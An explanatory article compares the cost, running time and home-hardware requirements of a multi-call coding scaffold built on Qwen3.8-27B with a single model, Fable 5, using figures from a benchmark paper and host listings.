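The median fairly describes a typical attempt, but the total cost depends on the mean. Memdoor's attempts cost $0.72 on average, more than Fable 5's $0.61 in the GVS5H paper and 50% more than the $0.48 for the paper's own Qwen3.8-27B team. A more expensive host can explain only part of the gap between the two teams. Even at $3.20 per million output tokens, $0.72 pays for more than 220,000 tokens, compared with about 186,000 per attempt in the paper. Memdoor's workflow may make more or longer calls, or its makers may have paid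 for responses that broke off and had to be restarted.

The $0.72 and the $0.61 aren't strictly comparable. One is an average over ten problems and the other over a hundred. Gao and colleagues multiplied tokens by list prices, while Memdoor's makers used a gateway where discounts and the choice of host affect the charge. The ten problems may also be unusually expensive for Fable 5, which succeeded in 80% of its attempts at them, compared with 90% on the full set.

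If Fable 5 cost its average of $0.61 per attempt on these ten problems, its fifty attempts cost about $31, or $0.76 for each of the 40 it solved. Memdoor's workflow solved 49 at $0.73 each, so the two would be about equally good value. Gao and colleagues tested cost differences problem by problem, so they must have Fable 5's actual cost on these ten, which would be better than the average for this comparison.

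### A 40-minute wait

Memdoor's median attempt took 40 minutes. Fable 5 writes only about 12,000 tokens per attempt, which would take about three minutes at 64 tokens per second, the speed that Memdoor's figures imply for Qwen3.8-27B. Fable 5's actual time on the same problems would depend on the speed of Anthropic's servers.

Forty minutes is too long for most interactive work. A programmer who wants to try a function right away will have moved on to something else, and if the program is wrong, another attempt takes another 40 minutes. The wait matters much less for jobs that can run overnight. Many problems can also run at the same time, although this doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

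The team's running time depends heavily on the host. OpenRouter's September listing included speeds from 16 to 902 tokens per second. An average attempt of 186,000 tokens would take more than three hours at the slowest speed and about three and a half minutes at the fastest. The fastest host charges $1.49 per million output tokens, well below the price in the GVS5H paper, so keeping the bill low doesn't require slow attempts. OpenRouter's *Qwen* listing from another date shows what is probably the same host at 824 tokens per second, so the speed was not a momentary peak. If that host's build of the model is as accurate as the one Gao and colleagues ran, the team could be almost as fast as a single call to Fable 5.

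### Running it on one's own hardware

The main hardware requirement is memory. Models often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues ran the model in *FP8*, a format that uses one byte per parameter, which reduces this to 27 gigabytes. A 4-bit version needs about 14 gigabytes. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can take several gigabytes for a long response.

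AkitaOnRails ran a Qwen3.8 model of this size on an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The FP8 version leaves about five gigabytes free, which may be too little for responses of up to 128,000 tokens. A 4-bit version would fit easily, but rounding the parameters that heavily can make a model less accurate, and the GVS5H scores are for FP8. Running the model "on a single GPU" is realistic, but a home user may not be able to run the version that scored 92.4%.

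Speed depends on how fast the card can read its memory, because it normally has to read all the parameters for every token. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes per second, which limits it to roughly 65 tokens per second in FP8 and 130 in 4-bit, unless the software produces several tokens at once. At 64 tokens per second, an average attempt takes 48 minutes, and a pass over 100 problems, done one at a time, takes more than three days.

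The card draws up to 575 watts, so such a pass would use about 46 kilowatt-hours, or $7 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far less than the $47.82 that Gao and colleagues calculate, but slightly more than the cost of the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next team, which includes the use of someone else's hardware. If the card costs $3,000, the savings over Fable 5 would cover its price after about 56 passes, or six months of continuous use. Working on several problems at once would shorten this considerably, since the card can then read the parameters once and write a token for each problem, but every additional problem needs its own memory.

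Saving money is a weak reason to run the team at home, except for people who already own a suitable graphics card. Privacy and independence are stronger reasons. A company can use the model on code that it isn't allowed to send to an outside provider, and no provider can limit the model's use, raise its price, change it or withdraw it.

For those users, Fable 5 may not be an option, and they have to decide whether the scaffold is worth the extra time on their own card. At 64 tokens per second, a single call to Qwen3.8-27B takes about 19 minutes on average and solves two-thirds of the hard problems. The scaffold takes about 48 minutes on the same card and solves more than nine-tenths.
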